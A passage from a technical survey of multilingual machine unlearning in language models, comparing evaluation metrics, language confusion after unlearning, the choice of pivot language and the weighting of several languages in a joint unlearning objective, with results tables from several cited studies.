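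However, it tests only one wording of the answer. In "The author was born in Baku", only "Baku" reveals the fact, but the other tokens also affect the average. Low likelihood also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Skow and colleagues took nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages and ran unlearning in all six. Every run met the stopping rule, yet 13.7 percent of the generated answers still disclosed every part of the fact. Some of those may have been lucky guesses that the oracle would also have made.

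They also report extraction strength, the share of the correct answer that the model can reproduce exactly after the tester supplies the beginning. If the model must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to get the remaining 15 right, the score is 0.75.

The ratio behind TOFU's forget quality is the *truth ratio*. For a question $x$ with wrong answers $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the right one, it is

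$$\text{truth ratio}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat y_i\mid x)^{1/|\hat y_i|}}{P(\tilde y\mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

A model that has learned the fact assigns much lower probability to the wrong answers than to the right one, so its ratio is low. The forget-quality p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of this ratio.

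The truth ratio is a sensible measure, but the p-value is an awkward way to summarise it because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. On TOFU's 10 percent split, which has 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 between the distributions is enough to bring the p-value down to 0.05. On the 1 percent split, which has 40 questions, the gap has to be about 0.30. A model could therefore pass on the small split with leftover knowledge that would make it fail on the large one.

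A low p-value also doesn't show which way the model differs from the oracle. In the English comparison by Lizzo and Heck, Llama 3 had a forget quality of about $2\times10^{-15}$ before unlearning. After gradient ascent, its utility was zero and its forget quality had fallen to about $10^{-22}$. Someone who saw only the forget quality might conclude that the model remembered the facts better than before.

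To measure forget quality in a multilingual test, the tester must also translate the wrong answers and the paraphrase, and run the oracle in every language.

Entailment scoring is based on the text the model generates. Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to check whether the generated answer and the correct one imply each other. This method accepts reworded answers that an exact comparison would reject. Native speakers checked the entailment model on 50 samples per language, which is enough to find serious failures but not small differences between languages. If the model were right 90 percent of the time in a language, the margin of error on 50 samples would be about 8 percentage points. Answers that reveal only part of a fact are also hard to score, because the full answer implies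 the partial one but the partial one doesn't imply the full answer.

To account for partial answers, Skow and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, as a judge. They split the correct answer into separate facts, and the judge marks whether the response discloses each one fully, partially or not at all. A response counts as full leakage if it fully discloses every fact, and as "any disclosure" if it at least partially discloses one. The judge separately flags gibberish and responses in the wrong language, but still counts what flagged responses disclose.

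They compared the judge with a person who labelled 192 facts without seeing its verdicts. The answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, smaller than the models in their main experiments. The last column shows how far the judge's rate fell below the person's, with 95 percent intervals for the difference in brackets.

| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Judge's rate minus the person's |
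|---|---|---|---|
| Status of each fact (none, partial, full) | 81.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Full leakage | 94.7% | 0.86 | −4.1 points (−9.9 to +0.4) |
| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 | −11.4 points (−17.9 to −6.2) |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The judge recognises complete leaks well but tends to miss partial ones, so if it reports a 50 percent rate of any disclosure, the true rate might be closer to 60 percent. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute rates, as long as the judge misses about as much for each method. A single rater also provides limited evidence for calibration, particularly when disagreements are often about what counts as partial.

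Researchers have designed further measures for multilingual unlearning in particular, such as the knowledge separability and knowledge persistence scores.

### When the model answers in another language

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) greatly strengthened the case for judging answers by their meaning. It found that some models revealed supposedly forgotten facts in a different language from the question. This is called language confusion, and it can make unlearning look perfect on a test that expects the answer in the question's language.

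The dataset describes 40 invented people, each with a gender, birthday, job, birthplace, religion, education and hobby, and has one question about each attribute. GPT-4o translated the question templates and attribute values from English into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, which brought the total to 1,400 question-and-answer pairs. Names stayed in English. Qwen2 7B, which is strongly multilingual, and Llama 2 7B, which was trained mostly on English, then learned all five versions almost perfectly.

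Hwang and colleagues ran unlearning on English forget examples only, using gradient ascent and GradDiff for four passes over the data. They scored the results with two reference-based metrics, which compare the model's text with a stored correct answer. Exact match requires the two texts to be identical, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order.

After English-only unlearning, Qwen2 replied in Chinese to questions in English, German, Korean and Russian. Both metrics therefore gave zero on the forget questions in those four languages, even though the model had not necessarily forgotten the answers. Scores on the retained questions also fell to about zero in those languages, while the score on the Chinese forget questions was still 0.64. Asked in German about Melanie Ball's education, the model correctly replied in Chinese that she had graduated from high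 school, which was one of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

To measure the confusion, they propose the N-gram-based Language-Mix score, or N-Mix. It breaks an answer into overlapping fragments of $n$ units and runs a language detector on each. If $S_n$ is the set of fragments,

$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n)=100\times\frac{\text{fragments of } S_n \text{ not in the question's language}}{|S_n|}$$

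The final score averages this over $n=3,4,5,6$. It ranges from about 0 for an answer entirely in the right language to about 100 for one entirely in another language. Because it is computed on fragments, the score also reflects language switches halfway through an answer.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer contained the required information, in any language. The table gives their results for Qwen2 with GradDiff. The exact-match and disclosure columns cover forget questions after English-only unlearning.

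| Question language | Exact match | Judged disclosure | N-Mix, English-only unlearning | N-Mix, unlearning in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 0.15 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 1.87 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 95.71 | 0.00 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.50 | 79.14 | 0.40 |

So the model still disclosed about half the facts, and exact match missed every disclosure outside Chinese. By the judge's scoring, the model also answered 92 percent of retained questions correctly, so the apparent collapse in utility was mostly an artefact of exact match. To check the judge, Hwang and colleagues used it on Llama 2, which answered in the language of the question. The judge's scores agreed with exact match in four languages and differed only in English, where the judge's score was 0.43 and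 the exact-match score was 0.36.

A second multilingual model, Llama 3.1, learned a version of the data in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. After English-only unlearning, it answered English questions mainly in Spanish, with an N-Mix of 99.14. German questions scored 9.36, and questions in the other three languages scored less than 1. Unlearning in all five languages reduced the average N-Mix from 21.84 to 0.49. This shows that multilingual forget examples prevent the language switch, but not that they remove more of the facts.

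Their explanation is that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the English answer, and a multilingual model can most easily meet that objective by giving the same answer in a nearby language. This fits Llama 3.1 fairly well, because the English questions were the ones affected. It fits Qwen2 less well, because the model also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, although answers in those languages were never part of the unlearning. In the models' internal representations, Chinese was closest to English in Qwen2 and Spanish was closest in Llama 3.1, but the margins were small (0.94 for Spanish and 0.93 for German).

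The problem seems to occur only when models have learned the facts in several languages. N-Mix stayed close to zero when both models learned and unlearned the data in English only, so English-only runs don't always produce confusion on this scale.

The experiment was also very small. All its forget scores are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the forget set covered two people, with 14 questions per language. The gap between 0.43 and 0.64 would then be only three answers. There was also no retain-only oracle, and some attributes are easy to guess because gender has only two possible values, and religion and education have three each. A model that had learned the possible values but nothing about these people would guess about 20 percent of the answers correctly. The judged disclosure rate of 0.50 is therefore evidence that substantial knowledge remained, but less than half of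 the original.

Word overlap can also overstate how much a model remembers. If the correct answer is "This person was born in Mexico", the answer "This person was born in Japan" matches five of the six words and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.83, although the fact is wrong. On English forget questions, Llama 2 scored 0.36 on exact match and 0.87 on ROUGE-L, which means its wrong answers averaged about 0.80 on ROUGE-L. A reader who saw only the ROUGE-L score would think the model had forgotten almost nothing.

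Word overlap is still used to measure forgetting. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests four unlearning methods on TOFU's 40 forget questions in seven languages other than English, and counts an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95 percent) counted as leaks, while adversarial English prompts succeeded 73 to 84 percent of the time on average. The low multilingual rate may be real, but an answer that reveals the fact in a different language from the reference would usually score below the threshold. Checking the language of the answers, or having a multilingual judge read them, would help show whether leaks were missed.

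### Passing a test and protecting privacy

Even with better scoring, a test covers only the questions its designers thought to include. Lizzo and Heck call success on a fixed set of questions *behavioural forgetting*. They distinguish it from *information inaccessibility*, where nobody can recover the information by any method within a stated threat model. They use "access path" for any way of retrieving the same fact, such as a paraphrase, a translation, another script or a deliberate attack.

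Their evidence comes from cTOFU, a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers approved 93 to 99 percent of 400 sampled items in each translated version. The unlearning method, UNLEARN, trains a small set of weight changes that capture the forget data, removes the part that overlaps with related tasks, and subtracts the rest from the model's weights. The table shows forget quality after unlearning TOFU's 10 percent forget set in English alone. Lizzo and Heck count a score above 0.1 as a pass. They tested each model only in languages that its original training covered.

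| Test language | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |
| Chinese | – | below 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Chinese, Latin letters | – | below 0.001 | 0.153 |

All three models would have passed a test in English, Spanish or Italian. Llama 3 and Aya 23 passed in romanised Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi. The failures were clearer in the other direction. After unlearning in native-script Hindi, Llama 3 passed only in that script, with a forget quality of 0.154, compared with 0.002 in English.

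These results support the argument, but less directly than they first appear to. A model fails a forget-quality test when it differs from the oracle, either because it retains too much of the forget set or because unlearning damaged it. Llama 3's utility in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after the English unlearning, so damage is a real possibility there. Mixtral's utility in Chinese was only 0.05 before any unlearning, which makes its failures in Chinese hard to interpret. Some failures also depend on the cutoff. After unlearning in romanised Hindi, Llama 3 scored 0.072 in Spanish and 0.052 in Italian, which fail at 0.1 but would pass at the more common 0.05.

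The Chinese answers that Hwang and colleagues obtained from Qwen2 are more direct evidence, because readers can see the disclosed fact in them. One such answer is enough to refute a claim that the information is inaccessible, whatever the scores in other languages.

Lizzo and Heck argue that even when broader testing takes too many resources, a fixed test supports only the narrower claim that the model passed that test. They acknowledge that they studied one unlearning method on invented facts, so the failures may be larger or smaller with other methods or with personal data from pretraining.

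Lizzo and Heck propose testing at three levels of increasing difficulty: the original benchmark questions, versions of those questions with the same meaning, and deliberate attempts at recovery, including brief retraining. The last level matters most for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can do more than ask questions. Xiang and colleagues, for example, recovered many suppressed answers by adjusting the model's internal activations. A model that passes all three levels may still fail against an untested attack, so Lizzo and Heck recommend that any claim of forgetting list the access paths that were tested. For a deletion request, that list would include the languages and scripts of both the questions and the answers.

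## Unlearning in a single language

The easiest way to make a multilingual model forget a fact is to run unlearning in one language, the pivot language, and rely on the forgetting to transfer to the others. Training then needs no parallel forget set, but testing still requires questions in the other languages. The main decision is which pivot to use. One candidate is English, because forget examples are easiest to find in English and most models handle it best. The other is the acquisition language, in which the model first learned the fact. The two are the same if the model first learned the fact from English text.

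### English or the acquisition language

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, compared the two choices using false news. They summarized 100 real news articles and made a false version of each summary by adding a false claim. For example, they added to a summary about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York the claim that some works contained hidden messages meant to influence visitors. They then used GPT-4o to expand each true summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20.

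The 10,000 true articles stayed in English, while the 2,000 false ones were machine-translated into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. This simulates a case where a developer's filters catch harmful text in English but miss it in other languages.

Lu and Koehn trained nine versions of Llama 3 8B, each with the false articles in a different language, including English. They asked every model 100 questions about the false claims in all nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer repeated the claim. A comparison model that saw only the true articles almost never repeated the claims, so lucky guesses probably account for few of the repetitions. The claims spread between languages, but unevenly. The model that read the false articles in Hausa repeated 82 claims when asked in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language.

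They unlearned with GradDiff, using false articles as the forget set and true ones as the retain set. GPT-4o wrote new articles about the same claims for this step, so the forget examples did not simply repeat the training text. A run stopped early if the quality of answers about true news fell by more than 20 percent.

When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. For the other eight models, the result depended heavily on the pivot language. The table shows the change in the number of false answers.

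| Question language | Unlearning in English | Unlearning in the acquisition language |
|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | +11% |
| Acquisition language | −55% | −97% |
| Other high-resource languages | −63% | little change |
| Other low-resource languages | smaller drop, sometimes a rise | −84% |

Unlearning in English reduced false answers by 90 percent in English but by only 55 percent in the language of the original articles, so testing only in English would have missed the false answers that remained in that language. The 55 percent drop came early in the run, and further training didn't increase it. Unlearning in the articles' language instead leaves the claims available in English.

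Lu and Koehn explain the pattern by looking at which language the models answered in before unlearning. When asked in a high-resource language about a false claim, the models used English in 62 percent of answers and the acquisition language in 30 percent (an answer could mix several languages). They used the acquisition language more often when the question was in a low-resource language. Even for the true news, which the models had read only in English, the language of the false articles appeared in 19 percent of answers to questions in low-resource languages, compared with 3 percent for high-resource ones. If a French question leads the model to an English answer, making the English answer less likely will also suppress the response to the French question.

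The explanation is plausible, but damage to the model could account for part of the result. In a repeat of the experiment on the chat version of Llama 3, unlearning in the acquisition language cut accuracy on translated maths and science questions from 64 to 26 percent in Urdu and from 30 to 7 percent in Hausa. A model this damaged would probably repeat fewer false claims in low-resource languages even if it had not forgotten them. Unlearning in English did less harm, leaving accuracy at 43 percent in Urdu and 27 percent in Hausa.

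The best result came from a forget set with half its articles in English and half in the acquisition language. It removed nearly all false answers in every question language, and accuracy stayed at 63 percent in Urdu and 30 percent in Hausa. This is not single-language unlearning, but it uses the same number of forget examples. The choice of languages matters more than their number here. When Lu and Koehn spread the forget set over 20 languages that included neither English nor the acquisition language, false answers rose by 30 percent in English and by 117 percent in low-resource languages.

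All of this assumes that the engineer knows the acquisition language. Lu and Koehn suggest finding it with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For the model that learned the claims in Armenian, the Armenian version of the false articles had a perplexity of 1.09, compared with 3.43 for an untouched Llama 3. For the model that learned them in German, the German version scored 1.21, compared with 2.21. The comparison matters because German had the lowest perplexity even in the untouched model. The method may work less well in practice, because these models were trained on 20 articles about every claim, and a fact that appeared only once or twice in pretraining would lower perplexity less.

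### When the model learned the fact in one language

Xiang and colleagues tested more combinations of acquisition language and pivot. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in one of five languages, then unlearned two of the dataset's fictional authors in each of the five languages in turn. The table shows how the score on the forget questions, asked in the acquisition language, changed. Each figure is an average over five choices of authors. The 95 percent intervals are ±1 to ±9 points, except for facts learned in English and unlearned in Turkish, where the interval is ±13.

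| Facts learned in | Score before | English pivot | Chinese pivot | German pivot | Russian pivot | Turkish pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The acquisition language is by far the best pivot in every row. English is a partial substitute for Turkish and German and a poor one for Russian. For Chinese, it had no measurable effect (a change of 0 ± 7 points). Always unlearning in English would therefore leave Chinese speakers able to retrieve facts the model learned in Chinese.

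The Turkish row is surprising because the model scored only 11 on those facts in English before unlearning, yet training it to refuse the English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. A language can therefore serve as a pivot even when the model scores low in it.

The table omits scores in the remaining languages after unlearning in the acquisition language. Xiang and colleagues tested those languages too, but scores were only 4 to 16 before unlearning. After unlearning in Turkish, for instance, scores on the facts learned in Turkish fell from 11 to 7 in English and from 10 to 9 in Chinese. Without a retain-only oracle, we cannot tell whether the last 7 or 9 points are leftover knowledge or the score a model would get by guessing.

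To provide the missing comparison, Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three model families in 27 languages each. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model in the language it was fine-tuned in and compared the results with oracles across the other 173 language–script pairs. The table gives percentages averaged over all 81 models, with 100 percent removal matching the oracle.

| Method | Removal when only the question changes language | Removal when question and answer both change | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
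|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

Even with the best pivot, SimNPO and RMU achieved less than 90 percent forgetting in most languages. GradDiff reached 90 percent in 71 percent of languages, but that share includes languages in which it over-forgot.

The two removal columns also show percentages of different amounts, a gain in probability of 0.47 in the first case and only 0.09 in the second. After RMU, about 9 percent of the first gain and 37 percent of the second remained. As a rough estimate, multiplying the averages leaves about 0.04 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. So although the percentages make answers in other languages look like the bigger problem, a user might recover just as much by asking in another language and accepting the answer in the original one.

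### When the model learned the fact in several languages

A public figure's biography probably appears in a model's training data in many languages. Farashah and colleagues come closest to testing this case. They fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on TOFU in all ten of the study's languages together, then unlearned the two authors in the forget set in one language at a time.

They used GradDiff, NPO and GradDiff-KL, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retained text. For English questions, the fine-tuned model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.98, and the oracle gave them 0.09. The second column of the table shows that probability after unlearning with GradDiff. The next two columns give residual access, calculated from the published probabilities and averaged over the nine languages other than the pivot. The last column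 shows the average rise in perplexity on ordinary web text in all ten languages. A larger rise means more general damage.

| Pivot | English questions, GradDiff | Residual access elsewhere, GradDiff | Residual access elsewhere, GradDiff-KL | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 49% | 39% | 0.55 |
| French | 0.32 | 52% | 38% | 1.02 |
| Indonesian | 0.34 | 52% | 23% | 0.82 |
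| Korean | 0.29 | 53% | 39% | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 57% | 24% | 0.73 |
| Farsi | 0.67 | 60% | 43% | 1.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.63 | 63% | 32% | 0.88 |
| Japanese | 0.69 | 66% | 40% | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 0.68 | 69% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hindi | 0.78 | 73% | 62% | 1.25 |

Unlearning in a single language does not come close to removing the target information in the others, whichever language is used. With GradDiff, English works best, but the model still keeps about half of its access to the information in other languages, ranging from 16 percent in French to 82 percent in Hindi. English also raises perplexity the least, which is a good reason to choose it when the candidate languages otherwise perform similarly.

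The ranking changes under GradDiff-KL, with Indonesian and Russian ahead of English. Part of their lead may come from harsher training. The Indonesian run cut the probability of retained answers in Indonesian from 0.96 to 0.55, while the English run caused a smaller drop in English, from 0.98 to 0.76.

Farashah and colleagues conclude that the effects of unlearning stay mostly within one language and that this pattern hardly depends on the method. The ranking of language pairs was similar across methods, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92, but the amount of transfer differed. After English unlearning with NPO, about 84 percent of the access remained in the other nine languages, compared with 49 percent for GradDiff. But NPO also caused less forgetting in English itself, where the probability of the correct answers was still 0.25. All runs lasted five passes over the data, and a longer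 NPO run might have closed some of the gap.

Learning a fact in several languages doesn't necessarily make transfer weaker. Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned models in three languages at once. The first column below repeats their results for facts learned only in the test language, and the second gives their results for facts learned in that language, English and a third language.

| Test language | Drop after English unlearning, learned only in the test language | Drop after English unlearning, learned in three languages |
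|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 55 | 49 (with Chinese) |
| German | 41 | 47 (with Russian) |
| Russian | 10 | 4 (with Chinese), 10 (with German) |
| Chinese | 0 | 9 (with Russian), 10 (with Turkish) |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but how much the model has to forget depends on the languages in which it learned the fact. A model that learned a fact only in English has little to forget in Russian or Chinese, so unlearning in English solves most of the problem. A model that learned it in English, Chinese and Russian scored 97 in Chinese and 87 in Russian before unlearning, and unlearning in English lowered those scores by only 9 and 4 points. Unlearning in English alone would have left that person's details readily available in the other two languages.

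Results for stereotypes were more encouraging. Farashah and colleagues trained the same model to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped answer on multiple-choice questions. Training in English alone substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. However, the model may have learned a habit of choosing "Unknown" more than it lost the stereotype. Farashah and colleagues had to add a penalty based on general-knowledge questions because the model otherwise gave neutral replies to unrelated questions too. Such a habit probably transfers between languages more easily than the loss of a specific fact. Japanese answers shifted heavily towards "Unknown" after unlearning in almost any language, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting Japanese text, so some of the shift may come from damage to its Japanese ability.

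### Predicting which languages will follow

Farashah and colleagues tested how well three measures of linguistic distance from URIEL, a database of language features, predict the transfer of forgetting between the languages they studied. Distance in syntax, which covers features such as word order, was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the languages' inventories of sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for other phonological differences.

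A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation, so syntax is a weak predictor of transfer between any particular pair of languages. With GradDiff, for example, unlearning in Korean lowered the probability of the correct English answers to 0.29, a slightly larger drop than unlearning in French produced, although French is much closer to English in grammar and vocabulary.

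Xiang and colleagues conclude that script and language family both matter. To separate the two, they chose Turkish, which shares only the Latin alphabet with English; Russian, which shares only the family; German, which shares both; and Chinese, which shares neither. Their results fit the script explanation better. Unlearning in English lowered scores on facts learned in Turkish by 55 points, compared with 41 for German and 10 for Russian. But each category contains only one language, so the difference between Turkish and German could have other causes.

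They also argue that languages with a lot of pretraining data, here English and Chinese, are stronger pivots. English clearly is, but unlearning in Chinese lowered scores on facts learned in the other four languages by only 3 to 17 points, and Chinese was a weaker pivot than German for facts learned in Turkish.

Unlearning in a close relative of the acquisition language is also unreliable. Lu and Koehn used Dutch to unlearn claims learned in German, which removed 27 false answers to German questions. Using Hindi for claims learned in Urdu removed only 3. Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same in everyday speech but use different scripts, so this result also suggests that script matters. Using traditional Chinese for claims learned in simplified Chinese even increased false answers in low-resource languages.

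How far forgetting spreads can also depend on which language is used for unlearning, but single examples are weak evidence of the direction. Farashah and colleagues show a case in which English unlearning with GradDiff left the French answer about a literary prize intact, while French unlearning also disrupted the English answer. They take this as a sign that forgetting spreads more easily from French to English than the reverse. However, their GradDiff averages show a slight difference in the opposite direction, as English unlearning lowered the French probability to 0.24 and French unlearning lowered the English probability to 0.32.

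A more direct approach is to test the model itself. Xiang and colleagues asked questions in one language and told the model to answer in the acquisition language, a technique they call cross-lingual prompting. For facts learned in English, the model scored 61 points higher on German questions when it could answer in English instead of German. The gain was 29 points for Chinese and 27 for Turkish. A large gain means the model understood the question and had the fact, but couldn't express it in the language of the question.

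These gains also help explain the odd Turkish result. For facts learned in Turkish, the model scored 33 points higher on English questions when it answered in Turkish, so it could retrieve the facts when asked in English. Xiang and colleagues infer that the two languages share an internal representation, which English unlearning disrupts. For facts learned in Chinese, the gain on English questions was only 11 points, and English unlearning had no measurable effect.

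Across all 20 pairs of languages, the gains had a correlation of 0.50 with transfer, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The gains predicted transfer better than syntax did, but the two results come from experiments with different models and languages. An engineer can run the test before any unlearning, using only translated questions, and could at least use it to rule out pivots whose questions don't bring out the fact at all.

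Skow and colleagues found a similar connection with learning. In languages where fine-tuning increased access to a fact more, unlearning generally reduced it more in absolute terms, though not necessarily enough. Most of the languages in which unlearning worked worst were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese also appeared among them consistently. This may be because models handle both languages well enough to express the fact, while their scripts keep them at some distance from many pivots. A test in Spanish and French alone would miss two of the most widely spoken languages in which facts tend to survive.

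### Why the studies seem to disagree

Farashah and colleagues describe forgetting as mostly confined to one language, yet in Lu and Koehn's experiment, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of English-sourced false answers. Much of the difference comes from what each model had learned and which answers each test allowed.

| Study | Model learned the facts in | Pivot | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
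| Lu and Koehn | One language | English or the acquisition language | The model's choice |
| Xiang and colleagues | One or three languages | Each of five languages | Same as the question |
| Farashah and colleagues | Ten languages | Each of ten languages | Same as the question |
| Skow and colleagues | One language | The acquisition language | Both the acquisition language and the question's |

The model in the third row was trained on Hindi questions and answers covering every fact, and English unlearning did not target those examples. A model that learned a claim only from English articles has had no such training, and it may well fall back on English when it answers a Hindi question. Suppressing the English answer would then suppress much of the Hindi answer too. The figures of 82 percent access left in Hindi and 94 percent of false answers removed describe different situations, so both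 could be right.

The choice of answer language adds to the difference. Lu and Koehn let the model reply in any language and counted the false claim wherever it appeared. This realistically tests what a user would see, and it includes the English answers that English unlearning suppresses best. If they had required answers in the language of the question, the models would probably have repeated fewer claims before unlearning, and the percentage removed might have been lower. However, that requirement can miss leaks, because a model that has developed language confusion can output the fact in another language.

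Low starting scores have the opposite effect and make transfer look weak. As with the Russian scores described earlier, a small drop can be a large share of what the model knew. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, English unlearning lowered the German score for facts learned in English by only 7 points, but that score had started at 11. The 3-point margin of error also matters more when scores are this low.

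Aggressive training makes transfer look strong. After English unlearning with GradDiff, the model used by Farashah and colleagues gave the correct English answers a probability of 0.00, below the oracle's 0.09. The probability of retained answers also fell, from 0.98 to 0.74 in English and from 0.97 to 0.87 in French. With NPO, it was still 0.96 in both languages. Some of GradDiff's advantage in other languages therefore came with weaker recall of facts the model was supposed to keep.

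Retained facts can also help distinguish transfer from general damage. In the same English GradDiff run, the probability of the forget answers in Korean fell from 0.93 to 0.30, while the probability of the retained answers in Korean fell only from 0.92 to 0.84. General damage would have affected both sets more equally, so most of the drop on the forget set was probably transfer.

### When one language may be enough

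Unlearning in a single language is most likely to work when the model learned the fact in only one language, the engineer uses that language for unlearning, and the model could barely state the fact in any other language beforehand. These conditions could hold for a fact about a private individual who appears in one local newspaper, but not for one about someone with Wikipedia articles in twelve languages.

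Before training, the engineer should ask the model about the fact in a range of languages, requesting the answer once in the language of the question and once in the language in which the model is suspected to have learned the fact. If the model answers well in two languages with different scripts, the three-language results of Xiang and colleagues suggest that both need forget examples. If it answers well only in a language other than English, the experiment by Lu and Koehn favours a mixture of that language and English over either alone.

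After unlearning, the engineer should ask the same questions again. One option is to hold every language to the 90 percent minimum that Skow and colleagues set for source languages, though few single-language runs would pass. If there is no oracle to measure progress against, an answer that still states the fact shows that unlearning in one language was not sufficient. The test languages should include Russian, Chinese and some low-resource languages, even if the pivot has little in common with them.

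If the pivot language reaches its target during training but another language has stopped improving, as happened in the English runs by Lu and Koehn, more training on the same examples will probably damage the model without removing the fact. The engineer then needs forget examples in the language that has stalled.

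## Unlearning in several languages at once and weighting them

When forgetting stops improving in a language, the engineer can add forget examples in that language and train on several source languages together. This usually removes much more. In the nine six-language models of Skow and colleagues, full leakage averaged 55.3 percent after English-only unlearning and 13.7 percent after unlearning in all six languages, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3.1 to 16.9 percent. The engineer also has to decide how much weight to give each source language.

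### The joint objective

For a set $S$ of $K$ source languages, the loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\ell\in S}w_\ell\,L_f^{(\ell)}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{\ell\in S}v_\ell\,L_r^{(\ell)}(\theta)$$

Here $L_f^{(\ell)}$ is a forget loss, such as NPO or gradient ascent, averaged over the forget examples in language $\ell$, and $L_r^{(\ell)}$ is the retain loss in that language. The weights $w_\ell$ sum to 1, as do the weights $v_\ell$. Xiang and colleagues set all of them to $1/K$, so each of three source languages contributes a third of the loss. Lu and Koehn's best-performing mixture of English and the acquisition language amounts to a weight of 0.5 for each.

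Weights can also become unequal by accident. Shuffling all the forget examples together weights each language by its number of examples. If screening left 400 English pairs but only 300 of the 400 Hausa translations, the weights would be 0.57 for English and 0.43 for Hausa. Answer length can also skew the weights, because models usually split Telugu text into more tokens than the same text in English. A forget loss that sums over an answer's tokens will tend to give Telugu more weight, while one that divides by length, as SimNPO does, avoids this.

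Equal weights don't guarantee equal forgetting either. A model may answer questions about a fact more accurately in English than in Hausa, and its answers may be easier to suppress in one language than in the other. So it makes sense to measure progress in each source language separately, as the stopping rule of Skow and colleagues does.

The retain loss can cover more languages than the forget loss. Xiang and colleagues use the same languages for both, but results in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggest that good retention in the source language is weak evidence of good retention in other languages. In one test, after NPO with Arabic as the source language, a model scored 0.596 on retained facts in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. Some of that gap could come from language confusion rather than lost knowledge.

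Unusually, that test aimed to forget facts in one language while keeping them in all the others. In the joint objective, the same facts would go in the forget loss for Arabic and in the retain loss for every other language. The lesson for ordinary multilingual unlearning is to include retain examples even in languages that have no forget examples. An engineer without a Hausa translation of the forget set may still have Hausa text about other people, which could serve as retain examples.

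### Three training schedules

The joint objective doesn't specify when to train on each language. The simplest schedule is to unlearn the facts in one language at a time, first in English, then in French, and so on, which makes each run easy to tune and check. However, later runs can change the results of earlier ones, so the engineer has to test English again after the French run. Starting each run from the same fine-tuned model avoids this, but it produces a separate model for each language and no single model to deploy.

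Another schedule puts every language in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update, so every update follows the joint objective directly. The drawback is that batches become large, since 32 facts in ten languages make 320 texts.

A schedule that needs less compute picks one language at random each time an example comes up. If all languages are equally likely, the average update is the same as with equal weights, but individual updates are noisier. The engineer can also weight languages by changing these probabilities. Picking English 45 percent of the time has the same average effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 0.45.

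If the language for each fact is drawn at random on each pass, a short run can miss some facts in some languages. With ten equally likely languages, the chance that a particular fact has never appeared in a particular language is 35 percent after 10 passes over the data, 12 percent after 20 and about 1 percent after 44. These gaps matter less if forgetting transfers between the source languages.

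Training on every forget example may not be necessary to meet a stopping rule. The six-language runs of Skow and colleagues met theirs after 75 to 125 updates in batches of 16, so they used at most 2,000 of the 2,400 examples in the six-language forget set. The model must therefore have forgotten some facts in some languages without being trained on those exact examples.

### How LingTea weights the retain loss

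LingTea, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses random draws for both the forget set and the retain set. They took the idea from research on editing facts in multilingual models.

On forget text, LingTea uses gradient ascent. On retain text, it combines two losses. One is distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions of another model, called the teacher. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss measures how far the new predictions have drifted from it:

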